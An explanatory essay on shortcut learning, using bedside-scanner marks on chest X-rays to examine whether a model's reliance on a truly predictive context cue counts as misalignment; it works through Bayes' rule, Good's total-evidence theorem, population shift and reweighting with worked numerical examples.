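# When a shortcut is truly predictive, is relying on it misalignment?

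## How a scanner comes to predict disease, and why that raises a question

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a machine-learning model to rely on features of its training data that its designers did not intend it to use. A well-known example involves chest X-rays. Hospitals have fixed scanners and portable ones, which staff bring to the bedside of patients too ill to be moved. The two types leave different traces on the image, sometimes as plain as the word "PORTABLE" in a corner. Pneumonia is more common among patients scanned at the bedside, so a model trained on past X-rays to diagnose it can improve its predictions by recognising the type of scanner. The scanner's trace shows nothing about the lungs, but predictions based on it are right on average.

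Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, raised this possibility after studying three American hospital systems. Most of the X-rays from one of them, Mount Sinai in New York, were bedside scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Pneumonia rates differed even among Mount Sinai's portable scans, at 41.1% on the inpatient wards and 32.8% in the emergency department, which used scanners from a different manufacturer. Portable scanners can also come to predict disease when patients are well enough to move. *An overview of the National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database*, a British collection, reports that staff took portable scanners to dedicated COVID-19 wards, partly because these were easier to disinfect. The database's curators therefore expected more portable scans among the positive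 cases.

Covering the printed word would not remove all signs of the scanner from the image. Portable machines take X-rays from front to back, while fixed ones can also take them from back to front. In *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, Janizek, Erion and DeGrave (2020) trained a network that distinguished the two views without error on their test images. The pixels that revealed the view were spread across the image, including inside the lungs. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) found that the scanner explained more of the variation between hip X-rays than any other factor they examined.

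### The causal story

A causal graph represents each thing that can vary as a point and each direct influence as an arrow. For the bedside scanner a small one will do:

```
                  +--> choice of scanner --> scanner's marks --+
how ill the       |                                            |
patient is  ------+                                            +--> X-ray image
                  |                                            |
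                  +--> pneumonia ----------> lung shadow ------+
```

How sick a patient is affects both which scanner the staff choose and how likely the patient is to have pneumonia. The image shows traces of both the scanner and any pneumonia. The scanner does not cause pneumonia, so if a technician used the portable machine on a healthy volunteer, its marks would appear on the film and the volunteer would stay healthy. The marks and the pneumonia occur together only because they share a cause, which statisticians call a confounder.

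Other researchers draw the top of the graph differently. In Janizek and colleagues' version, pneumonia causes symptoms, the symptoms determine the department, and the department determines the scanner and the view. *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) treats an unrecorded hospital department as a cause of both the image's style and the pneumonia. All of these are plausible, and a real hospital probably has some of each, since pneumonia makes people ill and people who are already ill catch pneumonia more easily. In every version, the scanner's marks and the lung shadow reach the image by separate routes.

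*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) suggests checking the direction of such arrows by asking whether editing the image would have changed the answer the model is meant to predict. Erasing a lung shadow from an image doesn't cure the patient, so the disease causes the image, and a diagnostic model infers the cause from its effect. The paper adds that many datasets take their answers from radiologists' written reports, and a radiologist may have drawn on the image, blood tests or the patient's history. The "pneumonia" that a model learns to predict is then partly a record of what doctors thought.

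### Correlations with other origins

The link between the scanner and disease persists as the hospital adds more X-rays, because the way the hospital works keeps producing it. By contrast, if most of the pneumonia cases in a set of forty X-rays happened to date from Tuesdays, that coincidence would fade as the set grew.

It also differs from a link that somebody creates by carelessly joining datasets. Zech and colleagues combined X-rays from Mount Sinai, where 34.2% were labelled "pneumonia", with X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center, where 1.2% were. In the combined collection, the hospital of origin strongly predicts pneumonia. Some of the gap presumably reflects sicker patients, but Mount Sinai's labelling software was also more liberal, and counted an image as positive when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

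The same study shows how well a model can predict disease from such a link alone, without using any information about the lungs. It uses the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Ranking the joint collection by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. That rule can't distinguish between patients within either hospital, because every image there gets the same score. A bedside scanner's marks, however, can still separate sicker from healthier patients in the same hospital.

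*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, names these origins. A *world-induced* correlation exists outside the dataset. For example, waterbirds appear more often against water in real life. A *sampling-induced* correlation comes from how someone gathered the data, as when only the photographs of waterbirds carry a photographer's signature. The bedside scanner's correlation with disease is world-induced, at least in hospitals that work as described above.

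A world-induced correlation can still give rise to a shortcut, though definitions of "shortcut" differ. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions such as real use. A cue that never caused the model to fail would not count under that definition. The 2024 survey instead classifies cues by their relevance to the task, whether or not the model later fails. The broadest usage, and the safest while the definition is disputed, is to call a cue a shortcut whenever a model relies on it in a way its designers did not intend. Used this way, the word does not imply that the cue is uninformative or that relying on it does harm.

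### Base rates and Bayes' rule

A *base rate*, which medicine calls prevalence, is the share of cases in a group that have the condition. The group has to be stated because one patient belongs to many groups (inpatients, people over seventy, people X-rayed at the bedside), and each has its own rate.

A *context cue* is a feature of how, where or with what device a case was recorded, such as the scanner model, the ward, the hospital or the hour of a test. *Direct evidence* is what the input shows of the condition itself, such as a shadow on the lung. Context cues can be strong predictors. Badgeley and colleagues cite a study of hospital laboratory tests in which, for 68% of the tests associated with mortality, the timing of the order predicted death better than the result did.

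Bayes' rule states how to combine a base rate with evidence. It is simplest in odds. A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p* / (1 − *p*), so 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The *likelihood ratio* of a finding is its frequency among people with the disease divided by its frequency among people without it. Then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

If 20% of a clinic's patients have a disease, and a finding is three times as common in the ill as in the healthy, then the finding raises a patient's odds of having the disease from 1/4 to 1/4 × 3 = 3/4. That is a probability of 3/7, or about 43%.

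In this calculation, a context cue can determine which group's base rate supplies the prior odds, or it can count as another finding with its own likelihood ratio. Both methods give the same answer, provided the cue is counted only once.

A model's probabilities are *calibrated* if they match frequencies, so that 30% of the cases given a score of 30% have the disease. Halving every score would ruin the calibration but leave the AUC unchanged, because the order of the cases stays the same. One can also require calibration separately within each group, for instance for each scanner. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) points out that ordinary training tends to produce this. If a model can recognise the group, it learns the group's base rate along with anatomy, and its average score for the group settles near the share of ill patients that group had in the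 training data.

### When the patients change

The *training population* is the set of cases that a model learned from, and the *deployment population* is the set on which people use it. *Population shift*, in the broad sense, is any difference between the two in how inputs, cues and answers are distributed. (Castro and colleagues call this dataset shift, and keep "population shift" for a narrower case.)

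A shift is easy to repair if only the base rate has changed and the disease looks the same as before. *Prior correction* uses Bayes' rule to adjust the old probabilities, multiplying the posterior odds by the new prior odds and dividing by the old prior odds. Suppose that the clinic's model moves to a hospital where 50% of patients have the disease. The prior odds rise from 1/4 to 1, a factor of four, so the patient's posterior odds rise from 3/4 to 3, which is a probability of 75%. This requires knowing the new base rate but not retraining the model. Prior correction doesn't work for a scanner with different contrast, which Castro and colleagues class as acquisition shift, because the images themselves have changed.

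A *stable cue* has the same relation to the answer in training and in deployment. If that relation changes, the cue is *unstable*. *I-SPEC* (Subbaswamy and Saria, 2020) defines stability formally. The distribution P(*Y* | *Z*), where *Y* is the answer and *Z* is the set of features a model uses, is stable across a set of environments if it is identical in all of them. A model can then learn the distribution in one environment and apply it in another without adjustment.

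The arrow from severity to scanner represents hospital policy, so it could easily change when a hospital buys new machines or adopts a new infection rule. Janizek and colleagues found a case where the usual pattern was reversed. The view that portable machines take is usually associated with more disease, but in the Stanford dataset on which they trained, pneumonia appeared in 2.1% of those images and in 3.9% of images with the opposite view. A model that learned to associate the portable view with less pneumonia would be wrong to do so at a hospital with the usual pattern.

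A cue is stable only relative to a particular set of populations. Even direct evidence of a disease may not be stable. Castro and colleagues allow that a disease can appear differently in the anatomy of different populations, and they note that this difference is hard to correct for without strong assumptions.

### Two scanners and a thousand X-rays

An imaginary hospital has 1,000 chest X-rays, half from a bedside scanner and half from a fixed one. Pneumonia is four times as common in the bedside group. A certain lung finding appears in most patients with pneumonia and some without it, and both rates are the same for the two scanners.

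| | Bedside scanner | Fixed scanner |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 500 | 500 |
| Patients with pneumonia | 200 (40%) | 50 (10%) |
| Finding present, among the ill | 80% | 80% |
| Finding present, among the healthy | 20% | 20% |

The equal rates in the last two rows are a simplification. In practice, the view changes how large organs appear, so a finding may be harder to read on one machine than on the other. If we ignore this difference, the scanner carries information only about the base rate, so anything right or wrong with using it must come from its role as a base-rate cue.

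### What is in dispute

In this hospital, bedside patients do have pneumonia four times as often as the others, so a model that gives them higher probabilities has made no mistake about these thousand people. If relying on the scanner is a fault, it must be for some reason other than a false correlation. The problem might be applying the cue to patients for whom it no longer holds, or how a doctor who already knows about the scanner uses the model's output. It might also be a mismatch between what the designers wanted and what they rewarded, or judging one person by the rate of a group.

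Calling the reliance *misalignment* is a more serious charge than calling the model inaccurate. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe AI alignment as the field concerned with AI systems that pursue unintended goals, and they distinguish two ways this can happen. In a *specification failure*, the training objective or the data reward something other than what the designers wanted. For example, a hospital might want a model to read the lungs but reward it for matching the recorded diagnosis by any means. In *goal misgeneralization*, the objective is right on the training cases, but the model learns a different goal that fits them equally well.

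Designers can't avoid the question by removing all scanner information either. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review of large pretrained models in the field, notes that scanner and hospital variables may correlate with disease prevalence and severity as well as with recording artefacts. Forcing a model to ignore these variables can remove a shortcut, suppress legitimate information, or do both.

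There are three main views on what a model should do with such a cue. The first is that it should use all the evidence it has, because a cue that truly changes the probability of disease is evidence like any other. The second is that it should use only stable cues, because a relation that may not hold in the next hospital is unsafe to rely on. The third is that it should use only the evidence its task calls for. On this view, the same scanner mark may be appropriate evidence for a tool that estimates a patient's risk but not for one that is meant to report what the lungs look like.

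## The view that every predictive cue should be used

The case for using the scanner's marks rests on the *principle of total evidence*. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap argued in 1950 that anyone who estimates the probability of a hypothesis should take into account all the relevant evidence they have. Schurz (2025), in *The requirement of total evidence*, points out that for a prediction about a single case, this principle agrees with Hans Reichenbach's rule of using the statistics of the narrowest relevant group to which one knows the case belongs. For a patient over seventy who had an X-ray at the bedside, the base rate to use is therefore the rate among bedside patients over seventy, provided the hospital has seen enough of them to measure it.

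Evidence need not be physically connected to what it predicts. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) retells an example that Hosiasson, a Polish logician, gave in 1931. Somebody draws a card from an ordinary pack and lays it face down. The chance that it is a face card (a jack, queen or king) is 3/13, or about 23%. You then notice a mark on the back, and you know that only a fifth of the marked cards are face cards. The mark has nothing to do with what the printer put on the front, but it would be odd to keep betting at 23%. Supporters of the first view think of the word "PORTABLE" in the corner of an X-ray the same way.

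### The right probability for each scanner

In the imaginary hospital with a thousand X-rays, the lung finding has a likelihood ratio of 80% / 20% = 4. Before anyone looks at the lungs, the odds of pneumonia are 200 to 300 for a bedside patient and 50 to 450 for a patient on the fixed scanner. For the hospital as a whole they are 250 to 750. If the finding is present, Bayes' rule gives:

- bedside scanner: 2/3 × 4 = 8/3, a probability of 72.7%
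- fixed scanner: 1/9 × 4 = 4/9, a probability of 30.8%
- scanner ignored: 1/3 × 4 = 4/3, a probability of 57.1%

Counting patients gives the same figures. Among patients with the finding, 160 of the 220 scanned at the bedside have pneumonia, as do 40 of the 130 scanned on the fixed scanner.

A model that ignores the scanner would give all 350 of these patients a probability of 57.1%. That is correct for the 350 taken together, but it is too low for the bedside patients and far too high for the rest. The model also still uses the base rate for the whole hospital, 25%, and applies it to patients whose images show that they belong to a group with a different rate.

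Some philosophers hold that the laws of probability forbid ignoring a known predictive cue. If you are certain of a fact, your probability for anything else must equal your probability for it given that fact. Someone who is certain that an image came from the bedside scanner, accepts the figures above and still answers "57.1%" is therefore inconsistent. Schurz, who attributes this argument to Carl Hempel and Patrick Suppes, finds it too weak for practical purposes, because real people predict from the few relevant facts they recall and need a reason to look for others.

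### Good's theorem

If you are betting on a horse, you can work out its chances from the fact that the champion jockey is riding it, or from that fact and everything else you know. Both calculations may be free of mistakes, since each gives the correct probability relative to its own evidence. In 1957, A. J. Ayer asked why you should then bet on the second. The statistician I. J. Good answered in a three-page note of 1967, *On the Principle of Total Evidence*, by proving that someone who can look at a piece of evidence for free before making a choice never expects to do worse by looking, and sometimes expects to do better. Torsell traces the idea back further, to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and a 1954 proof by Leonard Savage.

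The proof is short. Let *u*(*a*, *h*) be the value of taking action *a* when the truth is *h*, and let *e* stand for what the observation might show. Define

*f*(*a*, *e*) = Σ*ₕ* P(*h* and *e*) × *u*(*a*, *h*)

This is the part of action *a*'s expected value that comes from the cases where the observation shows *e*. Someone who acts without looking has to pick one action for all cases, and can expect at most max*ₐ* Σ*ₑ* *f*(*a*, *e*). Someone who looks first can pick the best action for each result, and can expect Σ*ₑ* max*ₐ* *f*(*a*, *e*). For any given result, the best action for that result does at least as well as whichever single action the first person picked. Adding up over the results gives

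Σ*ₑ* max*ₐ* *f*(*a*, *e*) ≥ max*ₐ* Σ*ₑ* *f*(*a*, *e*)

The two sides are equal only when one action is best whatever the observation shows.

In the scanner example, the observation is which machine took the image, and the choice is whether to call the image pneumonia. Each correct call is worth one point. Without checking the scanner, the best policy for the 350 patients with the finding is to call them all pneumonia, which is correct 200 times. Someone who checks the scanner can call the 220 bedside images pneumonia and the other 130 healthy, which is correct 160 + 90 = 250 times. Patients without the finding are unlikely to have pneumonia on either scanner (14.3% and 2.7%), so checking it doesn't change the call for them. Across the whole hospital, checking the scanner raises accuracy from 80% to 85%.

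The theorem doesn't depend on what the person values. Schurz illustrates Good's proof with the example of using a barometer to decide whether to carry an umbrella, and he notes that the proof would hold even under a dictator who punished people for using umbrellas in the rain. The theorem also applies outside practical decisions, because a prediction can be treated as an action whose value is its score. Schurz argues that the result then holds for any way of scoring. In the imaginary hospital, the scanner lowers the mean squared error of the model's probabilities from 0.132 to 0.115 and raises the AUC from 0.80 to 0.86.

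Good's theorem is about gathering evidence, but it also applies to a model that already has the scanner's marks in an X-ray it has received. Torsell reports that Good counted consulting a record one already has as an observation, usually one that takes little effort. The theorem also requires that the action not affect the fact in question. A diagnosis meets that requirement because diagnosing pneumonia does not cause it.

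### What happens to patients on the fixed scanner

The cue raises accuracy by five points because it reduces false alarms across the hospital from 150 to 60, but it also increases missed cases from 50 to 90. The hospital treats an image as pneumonia when the model's probability is above the 50% cut-off, and on the fixed scanner even patients with the finding reach only 30.8%. The model that uses the cue therefore flags none of the 500 people on that machine and misses all 50 who are ill. The blind model would have caught 40 of them.

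Supporters of the view reply that the cut-off is at fault. A cut-off of 50% is right only if missing a case of pneumonia is exactly as bad as a false alarm, which few doctors would accept. If a miss is *c* times as bad, the hospital should flag a patient when *c* × *p* > 1 − *p*, or equivalently when *p* > 1/(1 + *c*). For *c* = 4 the cut-off is 20%, and the model that uses the scanner now catches the 40 patients on the fixed machine who have the finding.

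The table shows what each model does at the correct cut-off for three values of *c*. The cost counts each false alarm as 1 and each miss as *c*.

| A miss is as bad as | Cut-off | Scanner ignored | Scanner used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 false alarm | 50% | 50 missed, 150 false alarms (cost 200) | 90 missed, 60 false alarms (cost 150) |
| 4 false alarms | 20% | 50 missed, 150 false alarms (cost 350) | 50 missed, 150 false alarms (cost 350) |
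| 9 false alarms | 10% | 50 missed, 150 false alarms (cost 600) | 10 missed, 390 false alarms (cost 480) |

In the middle row, the two models make the same decision about every patient, so the cue neither helps nor harms, and Good's two sides are equal. In the last row, the cue prevents misses because the lower cut-off includes bedside patients without the finding, 40 of whom have pneumonia. The blind model cannot pick these patients out.

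So the cue never raises the cost as long as the cut-off reflects what the hospital wants. If the cut-off doesn't, the theorem no longer rules out a higher cost. Suppose a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, but the designers trained and tested the model for plain accuracy and left the cut-off at 50%. The blind model then costs the hospital 350, while the model that uses the scanner costs 90 × 4 + 60 = 420. Using true information has made the outcome worse, and the designers would have seen only that accuracy had improved. The supporters are right to blame the costs rather than the cue, but a hospital that can't be sure of its costs has a reason to be careful about adding the cue.

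Better direct evidence would also help the patients on the fixed scanner. If a finding appeared in 99% of ill patients and 1% of healthy ones, patients with the finding would have a 98.5% probability of pneumonia on the bedside scanner and 91.7% on the fixed one. Any reasonable cut-off would flag patients with the finding on either scanner. Schurz similarly argues that when a crude group statistic seems to lead to unfair hiring decisions, the remedy is to learn more about the properties that matter directly, rather than to suppress what one already knows.

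### Context in medical practice

Before a test, doctors routinely estimate the chance that a patient has a disease from context such as age, symptoms and medical history. They call this chance the *pre-test probability*. Giving the same context to the person who reads a medical image is more controversial, because someone who expects to find a disease may see signs of it that aren't there.

Loy and Irwig's *Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information* (2004) reviewed 16 studies in which the same readers interpreted the same tests with and without clinical information. Overall, the information made the readings more accurate, and it did not make them significantly less accurate in any study. A later review by Kehn Yapp and colleagues found 22 studies of radiologists, according to Health Imaging's *What impact do clinical histories have on radiologists' diagnostic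 performance?* With a clinical history, performance improved in 15 of the studies, did not change significantly in six and fell in one. Yapp's team suggested that a clinical history works like prevalence, by setting the pre-test probability that the reader then combines with the image, which fits the first view well.

This is decent evidence that context helps human readers, but weaker support for using scanner marks than it first appears. Six of Loy and Irwig's studies used invented histories, and the benefit was smaller in the ten that used real ones. A history can also help by directing the reader's attention, which a base rate can't do. *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting*, another systematic review, describes a 1988 experiment in which seven readers looking for subtle fractures in 40 limb X-rays were significantly more accurate when the history concerned the specific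 location. In a 1990 study of 247 chest X-rays, histories made no significant difference to five readers, who took an average of 6.5 seconds longer with them.

Comparing readers who have a cue with readers who don't can also overstate the cue's benefit. *New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy* (2006) examined breast ultrasound scans that doctors read with or without the patient's earlier mammogram in view. The AUC was 4.6% higher with the mammogram. But a reader who has seen the mammogram may be passing on what it showed, and whoever makes the final diagnosis has the mammogram anyway. The fairer test is to combine the mammogram with each kind of ultrasound reading and compare the combined results, and in that test the differences were much smaller. This is consistent with the principle of total evidence, which requires somebody to use the mammogram before the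 decision, but it suggests that this need not be the person reading the scan.

Context also improves computer models' predictions. In Badgeley and colleagues' study of hip X-rays, a model that used only the image predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.78. Adding facts about the patient, such as age and a recent fall, raised this to 0.86. Then adding facts about how the hospital handled the case, such as the scanner and the priority of the order, raised it to 0.91.

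*Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) distinguishes prediction from estimating the effect of a treatment or other intervention. Researchers adjust for confounders when they want to estimate such an effect. A diagnostic model only has to predict, and an association is useful for that whether or not it is causal. A high temperature, for example, is a useful sign whether it results from an illness or causes one. On this view, a critic who might object that a scanner is a confounder, and that good statistical practice is to remove confounders, would be confusing the two tasks.

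Dockès and colleagues tested this on UK Biobank, a large British health study, by training models to predict which participants smoked. In some runs the training sample was younger or older than the test sample. "Regressing out" age, which means replacing each feature with the part of it that age does not predict, made the predictions worse in every configuration, including those where the samples differed in age. However, age is a trait of the participant rather than a context cue in the strict sense, and the experiment changed only the mix of ages. The relationship between age and smoking presumably stayed much the same. The experiment therefore shows that discarding information that is still valid can make predictions worse, but not that confounders are always safe to keep.

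### Where a photograph was taken

Species recognition offers a cleaner example, because the context there is a plain base rate and hardly anyone objects to using it. The European toad and the spiny toad look alike but tend to live in different parts of Europe, so a naturalist who wants to tell them apart will ask where the animal was. Mac Aodha, Cole and Perona (2019), in *Presence-Only Geographical Priors for Fine-Grained Image Classification*, built this into a computer system. They trained one network to identify species from photographs and another to estimate, from the coordinates and the date alone, how likely each species was to occur. Then they multiplied the two:

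P(species | image, place) ∝ P(species | image) × P(species | place)

Adding the location raised accuracy from 60.2% to 72.7% on a 2018 collection of volunteers' photographs from the website iNaturalist, which has 8,142 categories, and from 63.3% to 69.6% on the 2017 collection. The location also helped a stronger image classifier that used larger images, raising its accuracy on the 2018 collection from 66.2% to 77.5%. The method made almost no difference on a set of photographs of everyday things, with categories such as "band" and "ipod", because these turn up almost anywhere.

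Researchers still use this multiplication. *Learning Administrative Boundary-Aware Location Encoders via Reverse Geocoding* (2026) applies it to the 2018 collection to compare ways of representing a place numerically. *Seeing Is Locating* (Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues, 2026) applies it to decision models, which are language models that output a probability for each label on a list. For four models with public weights, the location raised accuracy by 12.9 to 14.0 percentage points on the 2017 photographs and by 25.2 to 26.7 points on the 2018 ones. As in 2019, it did not help with everyday photographs.

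Even this cue partly reflects how people gathered the data. Volunteers take far more pictures in North America, Europe and New Zealand than elsewhere, so the network learns where people photograph a species as well as where it lives. Mac Aodha and colleagues acknowledge the bias and suggest that it may not matter much, because the photographs people will use the system on are probably biased in the same way. That is reasonable for an app that serves the same volunteers, but less so for a camera that a biologist leaves in a remote forest.

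### What the argument takes for granted

Good's theorem describes someone who has the right probabilities and acts on them. A trained model and its users may fall short of this in several ways, besides misjudging how bad each outcome is, which made the scanner harmful in the example above.

First, the model has to combine the cue and the direct evidence correctly. The multiplication used for species is valid only if the image and the place are independent given the species, and if all species are equally common to begin with. Photographs usually break the first assumption, since a background of desert or snow also reveals something about the place. If some species are more common than others, one has to divide the product by the base-rate odds, which are otherwise counted twice. In the imaginary hospital, the image alone gives odds of 4/3 and the fixed scanner alone gives odds of 1/9. Multiplying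 them gives odds of 4/27, a probability of 12.9%. Dividing by the hospital's overall odds of 1/3 gives the correct probability, 30.8%. Such errors are easy to make, and a neural network that learns its own way of combining evidence is not guaranteed to avoid them.

A model can also have a predictive cue without using it well. When Wongso and colleagues gave the decision models the coordinates as text and left them to work out how to use them, accuracy on the iNaturalist photographs rose by only 5.4 to 7.0 points, much less than when the researchers did the multiplication for them. The comparison isn't quite even, because the separate location network had learned from the collections' own training data. Using all the evidence can be impractical for people too. Suppes (1966), in *Probabilistic inference and the concept of total evidence*, observed that many working statistical methods leave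 out part of the experimental data because including all of it would be too unwieldy.

The person who receives the model's output also has to treat it as the final probability. The 72.7% for a bedside patient with the finding already takes into account which scanner was used. A doctor who thinks it is based on the lungs alone, and raises it because the patient was too ill to be moved, counts the evidence from the scanner twice.

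Finally, the base rates must be true of the patients on whom the hospital uses the model. Good's theorem is about what a person *expects* to gain according to their own probabilities, and it holds even if those probabilities are badly wrong. In one of her two arguments, Hosiasson assumed that the probabilities match the actual frequencies, and concluded that the better-informed gambler actually wins at least as much. In the other, she dropped most of that assumption and claimed only that the gambler's expectations are at least as high. A hospital cares about real patients, so it needs the stronger conclusion and therefore the stronger assumption. Giving the rates as ranges, such as "between 30% and 50%", doesn't solve the problem, because *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) shows that Good's result does not hold in general for people whose probabilities are ranges.

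Suppose a second hospital has the same mix of patients as the first, a quarter of them with pneumonia, but owns no bedside scanner, so every image carries the marks of a fixed machine. The model gives patients with the finding a 30.8% probability of pneumonia, when the true figure is 57.1%. At a 50% cut-off it flags nobody, so out of 1,000 patients it misses all 250 who are ill. Its accuracy is 75%, whereas the blind model's would still be 80%. Supporters of the first view would tell the hospital to keep the cue and apply prior correction. The odds of pneumonia for a patient on a fixed scanner have tripled, from 1/9 to 1/3, so the model's odds of 4/9 should also be tripled, to 4/3, which gives the correct probability of 57.1%. However, the hospital could not tell from any individual X-ray that the correction was needed.

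## The view that only stable cues should be used

Prior correction works only if somebody at the new hospital knows that the scanner matters and has measured the base rates there. Often nobody has done so, and a developer may train a model in a few hospitals and sell it to many others. Proponents of the second view therefore argue that a model used where nobody has checked the base rates should rely on relations that still hold there.

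Subbaswamy and colleagues describe a case from 2015 that shows the danger. A model trained on the records of hospitalised pneumonia patients learned that those with asthma were less likely to die. This was true of the records, because the hospital tended to send asthma patients straight to intensive care. But the work was meant to help decide whom to admit, and using the model that way could have led the hospital to withhold the care that had kept those patients alive.

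Training alone does not remove such cues. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, models tend to favour a cue that is easier to learn or less noisy than the features their designers intended. A word printed in the corner of an X-ray is probably both easier to learn and less noisy than those features.

The imaginary hospital still has a thousand patients, 250 of them ill, and scans half of all patients on each scanner. Only the split of ill patients between the scanners changes. Each model classifies an image as pneumonia when its predicted probability of pneumonia exceeds 50%.

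| Pneumonia rate, bedside / fixed | Accuracy, scanner used | Accuracy, scanner ignored |
|---|---|---|
| 40% / 10% (training hospital) | 85% | 80% |
| 25% / 25% | 77.5% | 80% |
| 10% / 40% | 70% | 80% |

The blind model's accuracy is the same in every setting because it depends only on how the lung finding relates to pneumonia. The other model gains five points of accuracy where it was trained but can lose ten elsewhere.

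### What makes a cue spurious

Researchers often call a cue that a model should not rely on *spurious*, but they define the word in different ways.

One definition of a shortcut is a cue that is informative in training but not in deployment. In *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026) formalize this by splitting a model's input into a core part *c* and a spurious part *s*. In training, *s* carries information about the answer *y* that *c* lacks, but in deployment *s* is independent of *y* once *c* is known.

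Their own example comes from numerical optimisation. The models predict which of two search algorithms will do better on a problem, using measurements of the values that the problem assigns to possible solutions. Both algorithms use only the order of these values, so stretching the scale unevenly does not affect them, but it changes many of the measurements. A model given all the measurements had an R² of 0.85 on the original problems and 0.23 on the stretched ones, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A model given only measurements that stretching does not change scored 0.45 on both.

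Read literally, this definition excludes the last hospital in the table, where the scanner is still informative but in the opposite direction. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) relies on a broader idea of an unstable cue that includes this case.

Another definition concerns what happens when the cue alone changes. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from a test that engineers already use, which is to alter something irrelevant and see whether the output moves. For example, a program that rates the sentiment of reviews should give the same rating if "tasty Mexican food" becomes "tasty Indian food". Let *X*(*z*) be the input that would have arisen if the cue had been *z* and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor *f* is *counterfactually invariant* to the cue if

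*f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z*′)) for all values *z* and *z*′

An X-ray model meets this condition if the same patient with the same lungs would get the same score from either scanner. A model that used the scanner as a cue would violate it even if the scanner predicted pneumonia equally well at every hospital.

The strictest definition comes from research on language. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that in a language understanding task, no single feature should carry information about the answer on its own. "Amazing" appears mostly in positive film reviews, but a competent reader knows it can also be sarcastic or negated. With two possible answers, this means P(*y* | *xᵢ*) = 0.5 for every feature *xᵢ*. Datasets easily violate this requirement. If the people who write the examples discard a fraction *r* of those in which a word appears with the less expected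 answer, the word predicts the other answer with probability 1/(2 − *r*). For *r* = 0.5 that is two-thirds, and collecting more examples in the same way doesn't reduce it. The definition doesn't work for X-rays, because a lung shadow is legitimate evidence of pneumonia on its own.

### A grammar for pizza and sushi

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses a toy grammar to show that a word can be informative about a label even if changing the word would never change the label. Every sentence has a subject, a linking verb and an adjective, as in "the pizza was delicious", and only the verb and the adjective determine whether it is positive. The grammar produces praise of pizza and complaints about sushi with probability (1 + α)/4 each, and complaints about pizza and praise of sushi with probability (1 − α)/4 each. If α = 0.6, then 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive.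 So "pizza" predicts praise, yet replacing it with "sushi" never changes a sentence's sentiment. The scanner's marks are like "pizza" in this respect.

The opposite case involves negation. Suppose half of the positive sentences say "was delicious" and half say "wasn't disappointing", while the negative ones are split evenly between "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious". Then "wasn't" appears in half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones, and so does "delicious". Neither word alone predicts the sentiment, but changing either one reverses it. A model made invariant to these words could not tell the positive sentences from the negative ones.

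Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, describe words like "not" as necessary but not sufficient. A cue's *probability of necessity* is the chance that changing the cue would change the answer. Its *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the cue to a case with a different answer would produce the original answer. Both are low for a director's name in a film review, so a model can safely ignore the name. The word "not" has a high probability of necessity but a low probability of sufficiency, so a model has to use it together with the words around it.

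Joshi and colleagues gradually erased individual cues from the internal representations of models that classify how one sentence relates to another. Erasing a planted pair of exclamation marks barely affected accuracy. Erasing information about how many words the two sentences shared, a cue that matters to the answer but doesn't determine it, caused a large drop in accuracy on the hardest group of cases.

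The scanner never changes whether a patient is ill, so its probability of necessity is zero. But the view affects the apparent size of organs, so a model that retained no information about the view might mistake a magnified heart for an enlarged one.

### Reweighting the imaginary hospital

The simplest way to make a model ignore a cue is to change how much each training case counts. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, do this with a record of the cue that is needed only during training. A case with answer *y* and cue *v* gets the weight

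*u*(*y*, *v*) = P(*y*) × P(*v*) / P(*y*, *v*)

The top of the fraction is how common the combination would be if the disease and the scanner were unrelated, and the bottom is how common it actually is. In the imaginary hospital, 25% of patients are ill and 50% have bedside scans, so if the two were unrelated, 12.5% of patients would be ill and have bedside scans. The actual figure is 20%, which gives a weight of 12.5 / 20 = 0.625.

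| | Patients | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, bedside scanner | 200 | 0.625 | 125 |
| Ill, fixed scanner | 50 | 2.5 | 125 |
| Healthy, bedside scanner | 300 | 1.25 | 375 |
| Healthy, fixed scanner | 450 | 0.833 | 375 |

In the weighted data, 25% of the patients on each machine have pneumonia, so the scanner carries no information about it. The lung finding is as informative as before, appearing in 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy. On each machine, 100 ill and 75 healthy patients have the finding, so the probability of pneumonia given the finding is 100/175, or 57.1%. Reweighting therefore produces the blind model without anyone finding and hiding the scanner's marks in the images.

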